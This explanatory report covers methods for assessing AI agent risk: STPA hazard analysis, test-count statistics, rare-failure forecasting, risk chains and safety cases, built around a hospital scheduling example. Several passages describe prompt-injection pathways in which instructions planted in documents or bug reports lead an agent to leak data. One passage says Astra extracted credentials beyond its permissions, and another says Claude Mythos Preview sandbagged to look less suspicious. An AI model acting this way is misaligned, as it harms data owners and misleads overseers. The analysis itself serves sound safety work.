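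The most serious objection to hazard analysis of an AI system is that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. It is hard to see how anyone could list the ways a system might go wrong without knowing what it can do. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that take instructions in ordinary language, raises a related problem. Automated hazard analysis typically starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and looks up the risks of each. This doesn't work when a user's instruction can create a behaviour that isn't on the list.

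The usual reply is that STPA starts from losses, which don't depend on what the model can do. This is true of the first step in the hospital's analysis, because patients need their appointments and their privacy however capable the agent is.

It is less convincing for the later steps. The list of control actions depends on what the agent can access, and an entry like "runs a command on the database" covers an unlimited number of different actions. A more capable agent may also add to the list. In simulation, OpenAI's Astra extracted a service's credentials and used them to read messages. An analyst who trusted the official permissions would have left this out of the diagram. The causes in the fourth step depend even more on abilities that people may not have discovered yet.

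Evaluations can fill some of the gaps in a hazard analysis. If a test shows that a model searches for credentials, the analyst can add that action, trace its effects and write a new requirement. But the test has to reveal the behaviour, and Anthropic's pre-release audits missed severe misalignment in one of its models. Somebody also has to reopen the analysis, and the hospital needs Requirement 5 partly because nobody would otherwise know when to do so.

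Requirement 4, which concerns the state of the appointments, would catch a missing appointment even if the agent had removed it in a way that no analyst had imagined, as long as the agent's actions didn't also disable the check. The objection therefore has less force against a system with a narrow purpose and a state that someone can check than against a general-purpose model. Doshi and colleagues concentrate on agents with a specific task for much the same reason, since it is difficult even to say what the safety requirements are when the scope is wide. A developer releasing a model to millions of people can list some of the losses it wants to prevent, but it can't draw a control structure for every place where customers will use the model.

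No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete, even for a conventional machine. The analysis gives reviewers a written account of what the analysts considered, so that someone who knows the clinic can point to what they left out.

### Using AI to do the analysis

STPA is laborious, and a language model can fill in tables quickly. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to use ChatGPT for STPA, mainly to find unsafe control actions in an emergency braking system and an electricity network. They compared its output with published analyses by human experts. ChatGPT was too unreliable on its own, but repeated exchanges between experts and ChatGPT sometimes produced better results than experts alone.

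Models have improved a great deal since then, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, still found serious weaknesses. They collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, all about a car that accelerates or applies drive force when it shouldn't, and tested nine recent models on 1,000 of them. For each driving situation, the models had to describe the hazard and say who was at risk. They also had to rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. These three ratings determine a safety class, which sets how strict the later engineering must be.

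The models were very good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. They were much worse at describing how the situation led to harm, where the best score for matching the experts' account was 0.2. The paper describes the models' hazard texts as often "plausible", but plausible texts that don't match the experts' account could mislead readers. On the safety class, the best model had a macro-F1 score, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, of 0.261 out of 1.

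Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made an important error more common. They assigned 41% of the cases that needed special safety measures to the class that needs none, compared with 14.9% without written reasoning. The study covers one type of malfunction, and a newer model might do better, but a fluent explanation gives an engineer no warning that its conclusion is wrong.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, is more concerned about the hazards that an engineer never thinks of after reading an AI's draft than about mistakes in the draft, which a reviewer can at least find. The draft suggests what kinds of hazard count, so other kinds come to mind less easily. Checking the draft takes time that the engineer could have used to look for hazards it missed. An engineer who does find one may drop it because the AI didn't mention it. Managers who see a draft appear in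 minutes may also allow less time for the whole job.

Siddique argues that these effects multiply. If each of the four left an engineer with 80% of the ability to find what the AI had missed, all four together would leave 41%. That is a loss of 59%, which is large but smaller than the 80% reached by adding four losses of 20%. Siddique's claim that the combined damage far exceeds the sum therefore holds only if the effects make one another worse, as time pressure plausibly does. The paper models the problem formally but does not measure it in an experiment, and its figure of 60 to 70% of effort going into checking is Siddique's own estimate. Siddique cites better evidence for the general danger from a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

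The practical advice holds whatever the exact numbers are. Engineers can do their own analysis before seeing the AI's output, and then ask it to look for gaps. They can also work separately from the AI and combine the lists, or restrict the AI to formatting and cross-references. Siddique considers the order in which people and the AI work more important than how capable the AI is.

The software that runs the analysis can also go wrong. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to their own AI-assisted STPA tool. The hazards they found included citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, writing a requirement too vague to test, and keeping no record of which model produced which result. Their tool therefore creates an empty slot for each of the four types of unsafe action under every control action, and the model must either fill it or explain why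 that type doesn't apply. No slot can stay empty, but the model can still fill one incorrectly, and a control action missing from the control structure never gets a slot.

In the hospital example, the engineers and clerks should first fill in the tables themselves, with a clinician in the room. They could then show the tables to a language model and ask what they had missed. Preferably, this model would come from a different supplier than the agent's model, because a model that mistakes weekly bookings for duplicates when it cleans up a database may well overlook the same problem when it lists hazards.

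## How far test results can be turned into probabilities

The illustrative hospital knows from its hazard analysis that its agent might delete a weekly patient's appointments, but it doesn't know how often to expect this. Somebody needs at least a rough figure before deciding whether the agent may keep making such changes without approval. The hospital's own test records are the natural place to look for one.

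### Counting clean runs

Let p be the unknown chance that the agent fails on any one run, and suppose it has passed n runs without a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely the record, so the testers look for the rate at which they would see it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the rate. The requirement that inspectors find all 29 planted cracks was based on the same arithmetic.

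Three hundred clean runs therefore support a limit of 1%. To support a limit of 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 clean runs. The 200 runs in the earlier example support a limit of 1.5%. If clerks sent five such requests a week, a 1.5% failure rate would mean about four wrong deletions a year. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 runs with one failure support a limit of 1.6%.

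The true failure rate may be far below the limit, and could be zero. But a clean record gives little confidence about a much longer period of use. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees 300 clean runs, should give the next 300 about a 50% chance of also being clean. For the next 3,000, the chance is about 9%.

### When the count misleads

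The rule of three assumes that runs are independent draws from the situations the agent will meet in use, which is rarely true of tests of AI models. The hospital's 300 runs might consist of ten wordings of the clerk's request, each repeated 30 times. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the wording, the repeats add very little information, and the hospital has in effect tested only ten cases. Ten cases without a failure support an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent runs. The right limit is somewhere between the two, but the testers can't tell where from a record without failures, because it contains no variation between wordings to measure. Testing 300 different requests would be better than repeating ten.

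The failure rate can also change when the system's use changes. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes bookings in 5% of requests that involve dialysis patients, who come several times a week, and in 0.1% of other requests. If dialysis accounts for 1% of requests, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If the hospital then opens a dialysis unit and the share rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 1.1%, even though the agent is the same.

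The assumption fails when an adversary chooses the inputs, so an average failure rate over ordinary inputs doesn't measure the risk from an attack. If one phrase in a million makes the agent hand over patient records every time, a test of 30,000 random phrases has about a 3% chance of including one that works. An attacker who finds such a phrase will use it every time, and the failure rate for that attacker is 100%.

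### The limits of testing in other fields

Safety engineers faced the shortage of test runs decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand, and nobody could change the software during that time.

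In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which project future failures from the rate at which developers find and fix faults, don't remove the need for excessive testing. They found the same for fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately written versions of a program not failing together.

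Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that reliability requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating such reliability than achieving it. A program might fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could learn this from testing it.

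The same limit applies to cars, even though the standard they must meet is much less demanding. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to drive driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. This figure again follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the source of the figure, found that some demonstrations would need hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

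AI developers have one advantage over car makers, because they can run many copies of a model at once and nobody dies in a simulated failure. They can easily do 30,000 runs with short prompts. For long agent tasks, 30,000 runs would cost about $13 million at $429 each, the median cost of Astra's attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network. Even with that many runs, it remains uncertain how closely the test resembles real use, whereas cars tested on public roads are driven in real traffic.

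### What engineers add to testing

Littlewood's general conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* is that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. Engineers who need higher reliability look for other kinds of evidence and design systems to make that evidence possible. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend keeping the number of interacting components low enough for an accurate reliability model, and designing software so that engineers can state its requirements mathematically and prove that it meets them.

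Requirement 3, the database's rule for removing appointments, is part of the system around the model. It is a few lines of logic, so the hospital can have an engineer check every case it covers, including cases that no tester has tried. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

Standards for critical software also regulate how developers work, partly because nobody has a reliable way to calculate a failure rate from the development record. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers detect defects, because the results of the available methods did not deserve confidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

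Independent layers of protection can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose 300 clean runs limit the agent's rate of wrong deletions to 1%. The testers also delete 300 appointments by hand, and the automatic comparison catches every one, which limits its miss rate to 1%. If the two layers fail independently, the chance of an undetected wrong deletion is at most 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The hospital needs 600 tests to reach that limit, instead of the 30,000 it would need if it tested the whole system at once. Its confidence in the combined limit is about 90%, slightly lower than for each separate limit, because either one could be wrong.

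The multiplication is valid only if the comparison catches the agent's deletions as reliably as it catches the testers'. The nightly job that renumbers bookings might cause the agent to delete a booking and also cause the comparison program to miss the deletion. If that happened with one request in a thousand, the true rate of undetected deletions would be at least 0.1%, ten times the calculated limit. Butler and Finelli's doubts about separately written programs apply here too. The hospital should look for causes that could make both layers fail before it does the multiplication.

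### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The developer of a popular model faces a much larger gap between testing and use. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to use small-scale tests to forecast failures at deployment scale. Wu and Hilton had earlier forecast how likely a model was to produce one particular token, and Jones and colleagues extended the idea to broader kinds of behaviour.

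Jones and colleagues' method uses the randomness in a language model's answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request on the first attempt may answer it on the thousandth. They call the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A tester who tries each query once would probably record a pass whether that probability is one in a million or one in a hundred. Measuring the probabilities shows how close each query came to causing a failure.

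The next step is to measure how the highest elicitation probability rises as more queries are tried. Suppose, with invented figures, that the highest among 100 queries is 10⁻⁶ and the highest among 1,000 is 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a third. The highest probability would then be about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, among 10,000 queries, and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one in 60, among 100,000. A tester who had never seen a harmful answer could therefore predict that some query in a large deployment would produce one fairly often.

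Each query gets a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the tail of the distribution of scores approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to higher scores.

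The test of the forecasts used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst score among up to 90,000. The score was usually the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little compute to calculate. On average the forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), but 72% came within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for most of the average. The forecasts underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the danger 72% of the time.

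An estimate that could be off by a factor of 50 is too imprecise for setting an insurance premium, but it is still useful to a developer who has seen no failures at all if it shows that the worst query in deployment will probably succeed one time in a hundred rather than one time in a billion. The method also did better on some other tasks. In one test, a model was given thousands of different job descriptions and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The method's forecasts of how many descriptions would lead the model to choose the bad action were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

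Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the overall chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Forecasts of this overall chance based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

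The experiments covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, because the researchers also had to run the "deployment" to check their forecasts. Extrapolations to billions of queries have not been checked this way. The method accounts for the size of a deployment, but it assumes that users send the same mix of queries as the testers and that attackers do not adapt their queries to search for the worst input.

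The method also requires some failures during testing. When fewer than ten queries in a set produced any harmful answers in 100 attempts each, the researchers increased the attempts to 500 per query. If the hospital's agent never deletes a genuine appointment in any run under any wording, the testers have no failures to fit a line to and can only use the rule of three. They could search for failures by running each of 300 wordings 100 times, but that would take 30,000 runs.

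### From a failure rate to a risk

A failure rate, even one known exactly, is only one part of a risk. How often patients' records would leak also depends on how many people try to steal them and what safeguards they face. In nuclear power, engineers combine such parts using probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each, often with fault trees and recorded failure rates for pumps and valves.

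Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that the classical method doesn't carry over directly because engineers cannot divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, and a capable model may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice.

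Assessors trace pathways forward from the AI system's capabilities, knowledge or access, and backward from a harm to its possible causes. In one example, an attacker plants a misleading document in the collection that an AI agent consults. The system stores the document, the agent later retrieves it while answering a routine question, and an instruction in the document leads the agent to forward sensitive data to an unauthorised recipient. An assessor can estimate each step separately, and a colleague who disagrees can say which step looks wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues choose to cover many pathways roughly rather than analyse a few precisely.

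### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

A group at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, chose the opposite trade-off. It had earlier complained, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack alone. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to supply that link for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind they estimate:

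expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split an attack's chance of success into the chances of its steps, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving to other machines, and assume that the attack fails if any step fails. They then use police, industry and media reports to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI. One security expert reviewed each of these baselines.

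Murray and colleagues then bring in evaluation scores from two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

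Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated ten factors at five difficulty levels for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. In this Delphi study, they made their estimates alone, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round. The researchers then used a Monte Carlo simulation to obtain a spread of possible damage. A computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplied these values.

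Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so for the other eight the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates as five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

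In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two it appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who sometimes judged that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker and sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline's. The narrower ranges lowered the average without any real change in the threat. A reader who saw only the final figures might have mistaken this flaw in the estimates for a drop in the risk from espionage.

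### A chain for the hospital

The same approach works on a small scale for the hospital's second loss, the disclosure of patient records. In this example, an outsider hides an instruction in a bug report, the agent follows it and gets past the access controls, and the alarm fails to stop the transfer in time. The figures below are invented, and each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened.

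| Step | Source of the estimate | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants a malicious bug report | Security staff's judgement | 2 a year | 0.2 to 20 a year |
| The agent follows the instruction | Safeguard test | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| The agent gets past the access controls | Capability evaluation | 30% | 15% to 60% |
| The alarm fails to stop the transfer | A few staff drills | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |

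Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.0012 thefts a year, or one in about 830 years. The result ranges from one theft in 100,000 years, if every estimate is at its most favourable end, to one in seven years, if every estimate is at its least favourable.

If the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so their errors partly cancel. If each range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, an analyst can combine them by converting the ranges to a logarithmic scale and taking the square root of the sum of their squared widths. The combined range extends about 15 times either side of the best estimate, from one theft in 13,000 years to one in about 55. The average over this whole spread is roughly 0.005 thefts a year, four times the best estimate, because the high rates are much further above the best estimate than the low rates are below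 it.

The squares also show how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. The number of malicious bug reports contributes 71% and the alarm 16%. The agent's two steps, the only ones that AI evaluators measure, contribute about 6% each. If perfect evaluations removed all doubt about the agent, the range would shrink from a factor of 15 either side of the estimate to a factor of 13. If the hospital knew how many malicious reports to expect, it would shrink to a factor of about four.

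Uncertainty isn't always this concentrated. In SaferAI's models, the four main factors contributed about equally. The independence assumption also makes the hospital's range too narrow, since a skilled attacker would both write more persuasive instructions and be better at avoiding the alarm. If the errors were fully correlated, the hospital's estimate would again range from seven years to 100,000 years.

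### The case for and against such numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing a number lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Two engineers who call the hospital's risk "low" may be making very different assumptions. Given the table, one may object that hospitals receive a malicious report every week, and they can check the queue to see whether that is true. The calculation also shows that drills on the alarm would reduce the uncertainty more than another round of model testing, which few people would have guessed from a description of the system.

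Comparisons between safeguards can be reliable even when the estimate of total risk is not. If taking away the agent's database password cut the probability of the third step from 30% to 3%, it would cut this risk tenfold whether outsiders sent two malicious reports a year or two hundred. Murray and colleagues consider such comparisons the sensible use of their estimates for now, and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

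The main objection is false precision. "One theft in 830 years" sounds like a measurement, and it is likely to reach the hospital's board without its uncertainty range, a factor of 15 in either direction. A wider range would only partly help, because the experts' ranges are also guesses. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

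The data behind the baselines are weak too. Attackers don't publish their failures, victims often hide successful attacks, and different sources give very different values for the same statistic. Nobody has data that directly connect a benchmark score to real attacks, so linking an evaluation to the rest of the risk model takes judgement. SaferAI's risk models also leave out improvements in defence, which probably makes their damage estimates too high. They assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, which will also make the estimates too high if safeguards improve.

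New kinds of attack pose a more basic problem. If nobody has yet carried out an attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor gives zero, which is not a useful estimate. The method also relies on experts' estimates of a typical value and a plausible range, but much of the expected harm may come from a rare catastrophe outside that range. Both problems, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge, are most serious for the harms that worry AI developers most, such as a loss of human control, for which there are no past cases to count.

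These problems are not a reason to leave out numerical estimates. Anyone who decides to deploy the agent has in effect judged the risk small enough, and the same gaps in the data affect that judgement even if nobody writes it down as a number. But a risk model is better used to choose what to test and fix than to certify that a system is safe.

### How much risk is acceptable

Established industries have roughly agreed on what failure probabilities they require. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions, such as an automatic shutdown. At level 1, a protection that has to act only occasionally may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without the protection to the risk they can tolerate.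 If a plant would have a serious accident once a year without the shutdown, and its owners can tolerate one in 500 years, the shutdown needs level 2.

A SIL applies to a specific protective function, so the hospital could set one for its automatic comparison but not usefully for the agent's general good behaviour. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000, the threshold for level 4, would take 30,000 planted deletions without a miss. The standard also prescribes development methods for each level, so a test record alone would not be enough. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E does not use software failure probabilities. It bases the amount of design and testing work on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. An engineer can establish how much control an AI agent has by reading its permissions.

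British safety law instead requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those figures is tolerable only if it has been made as low as reasonably practicable.

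The hospital can weigh the effort of a safeguard against the risk it removes much more easily than it can put an absolute figure on the risk. If an engineer could take away the agent's password in an afternoon and still let it do its work, the hospital could hardly justify letting the agent keep the password, even if nobody knows how many attackers to expect. But ALARP also requires someone to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable at all, and the hospital would need a figure it could trust for that.

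Statistics cannot settle how much risk people should tolerate. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), allowing driverless cars on the road before they are as safe as the average driver might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but public anger after a crash could end the industry.

AI developers had no shared scale of this kind in 2026. The capability thresholds in their policies do not include a maximum probability of harm. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise such policies for lacking quantified limits, which leaves room for loose interpretation. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected harm. Two readers could accept Anthropic's description of the risk from misaligned models as "low" even if their estimates of the probability differed by a factor of 100.

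## Safety cases: turning test results into an argument

The writer of a safety case has to set out the reasoning that leads from the evidence to a conclusion about risk. A rating such as "low" leaves that reasoning out. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition in Defence Standard 00-56, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A thousand pages of test results would not meet that definition, however good the tests were, because readers would have to work out what the results implied.

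### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree with its main claim at the top. Two common notations are claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) and goal structuring notation (GSN). In CAE, a claim is a statement about the world, such as "the agent cannot delete an appointment directly". Evidence is whatever supports a claim, such as a test report or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. GSN uses goals, strategies and solutions in much the same way as claims, arguments and evidence, and adds symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.

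*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to test. Both need a side-claim, which states what must be true for the argument to work.

In the hospital example, the top claim might be that no patient will miss treatment because of a change the agent made. The hospital could split this into two claims, that the database blocks the removal of any appointment with a valid order (Requirement 3) and that staff learn of any other missing or wrong appointment in time to restore it (Requirement 4). The side-claim is that these two cover every way the agent could cause a missed treatment. Writing the side-claim down makes it easier to see that it is false. The agent could break the program that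 prints reminder letters, and a patient whose appointment is correct might never hear of it.

The evidence for the second part comes from appointments that testers deleted by hand on the practice copy. To apply this evidence to the live software, the hospital needs a substitution, with the side-claim that the comparison program works the same way on both.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a case also needs an objective, which defines "safe enough", and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In a sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose model, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools. Once the model has improved by that much, the developer has to write a new case. The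 scope of the hospital's case would have to name the version of the supplier's model.

### What can make a capable system safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) introduced the argument types that most AI researchers now use, and Buhl and colleagues adopt them. A developer can argue that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it from doing so (control), or that it would reliably not do so even if it could (trustworthiness). Inability arguments rely mainly on capability evaluations, control arguments on safeguard tests, and trustworthiness arguments on behaviour tests. In a fourth type, deference, the developer relies on other AI systems that have judged the system safe, and so needs a separate reason to trust those systems.

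In practice, developers combine these types of argument. In arguing for Astra's release, OpenAI appealed to trustworthiness by saying that the model stays within its authorised scope, and to control by saying that monitoring would help if it didn't.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments but had no well-established methods for supporting the other types. They also saw that developers would need these less tested arguments just when their models had become more dangerous. In cybersecurity, that point had clearly come by September 2026, when OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

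### The cyber template, link by link

Goemans and colleagues worked out a detailed inability argument for the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They deliberately did not quantify "unacceptable", because a number would suggest a rigour that nobody yet had. Buhl and colleagues do use a number in their sketch, requiring the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million per year. By the rule of three, a developer relying only on its operating record would need 30 million years without such an event to support that figure.

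The first link divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which together cover every attack because one is defined as the opposite of the other. Nobody can test a model on attacks that haven't been thought of yet, so the developer instead shows that it will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. This could fail if the harm came faster than the response, or if the developer was reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it could not withdraw the model at all.

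Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence alone, with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument matters because a good monitoring plan shows only that the developer would probably notice a novel attack, not that the model poses no risk of one.

For conventional attacks, the next step in the argument is a set of risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI model would help someone without technical expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. Developers must test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. Goemans and colleagues note that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the set of risk models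 may be incomplete. The reasoning also relies on the assumption that attacks that are easy for people are easy for AI models, but an AI model might fail at a simple attack because of one awkward step that a harder attack doesn't involve.

The developer then has to connect the risk model to tasks that testers can run. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Its pass marks depend on how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. Volunteers in such a study may not try as hard as criminals would, which would make the marks inaccurate. A developer in a hurry to release might also choose tasks that its model does badly on. Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws may not measure a model's ability to do both in one attack.

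After choosing the tasks, the developer must choose the settings in which to run them. Testers can watch people use the model through a chat window, or let the model work as an agent with or without occasional help. Testing without the agent setting would leave a serious gap, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than they would by chatting with the model.

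The last link connects the score to the model's real ability, and it fails if testers get less out of the model than an attacker would. Goemans and colleagues say how hard testers should try depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further work brings little gain. Even then, a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has seen. To allow for this, they propose setting the maximum passing score low enough to leave a margin.

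They also consider sandbagging, but think the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it. That assumption is less safe now, since Claude Mythos Preview has chosen a lower-scoring submission in order to look less suspicious. Their main check is to train the model further on correct answers, which a model could defeat only if its abilities had jumped suddenly. They concede that such training can miss hidden abilities for other reasons, such as poor training examples.

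The template treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions should attach a probability to each one, which would be uncomfortable because small doubts about each link add up. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the five links. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be 59% sure of the whole chain. If no two links would fail together, the reviewer should be only 50% sure. To be 95% sure of the chain in that worst case, the reviewer would need to be 99% sure of each link, and few people would claim to be that sure that a set of capture-the-flag challenges represents an attack on a power station.

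Nobody could complete this argument for the strongest models of 2026, because a model that solves 73% of expert-level challenges is well past apprentice level. But a developer who argued from safeguards instead would still have to justify most of the same steps, because a red team is a substitute for real attackers, much as the challenges are a substitute for real attacks.

### Arguing against your own case

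Goemans and colleagues call the weak points in their template defeaters, and leave several to be answered in a full safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have come to think that many engineers write them too trustingly. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter method in which answering defeaters is a large part of the work.

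*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises the method. The writer of a safety case builds the argument from only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, substitution, decomposition, calculation, and bringing in evidence. The steps should generally be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Where the larger claim might still be false, the writer must add a side-claim or find more evidence.

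Anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the tree. A defeater is itself a claim, so it needs its own argument for or against. At the hospital, an engineer might write, "The comparison program misses deletions that happen while the nightly job is renumbering bookings." Testers could refute this by deleting appointments during the job and checking that the alarm goes off every time. If they couldn't refute it, the hospital would have to fix the program or formally accept the doubt as a residual risk. Either way, the defeater stays in the file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how it was handled.

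A counter-case is a larger argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby also want people to write counter-cases when they accept the technical facts but disagree about which risks are worth taking.

They are equally suspicious of evidence. In the spirit of Bayes' rule, an evaluator should ask how much a result adds to people's existing confidence in a claim, and whether it also supports the opposite claim.

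They also separate what testers measured from what they want to conclude. "We ran 300 requests and no genuine appointment disappeared" is a measurement. Concluding from it that the agent will not remove genuine appointments from the live software requires a theory of why the tests represent real use. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluators mostly lack such theories. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare failures is an attempt at one, but nobody has checked it at the scale of a large deployment.

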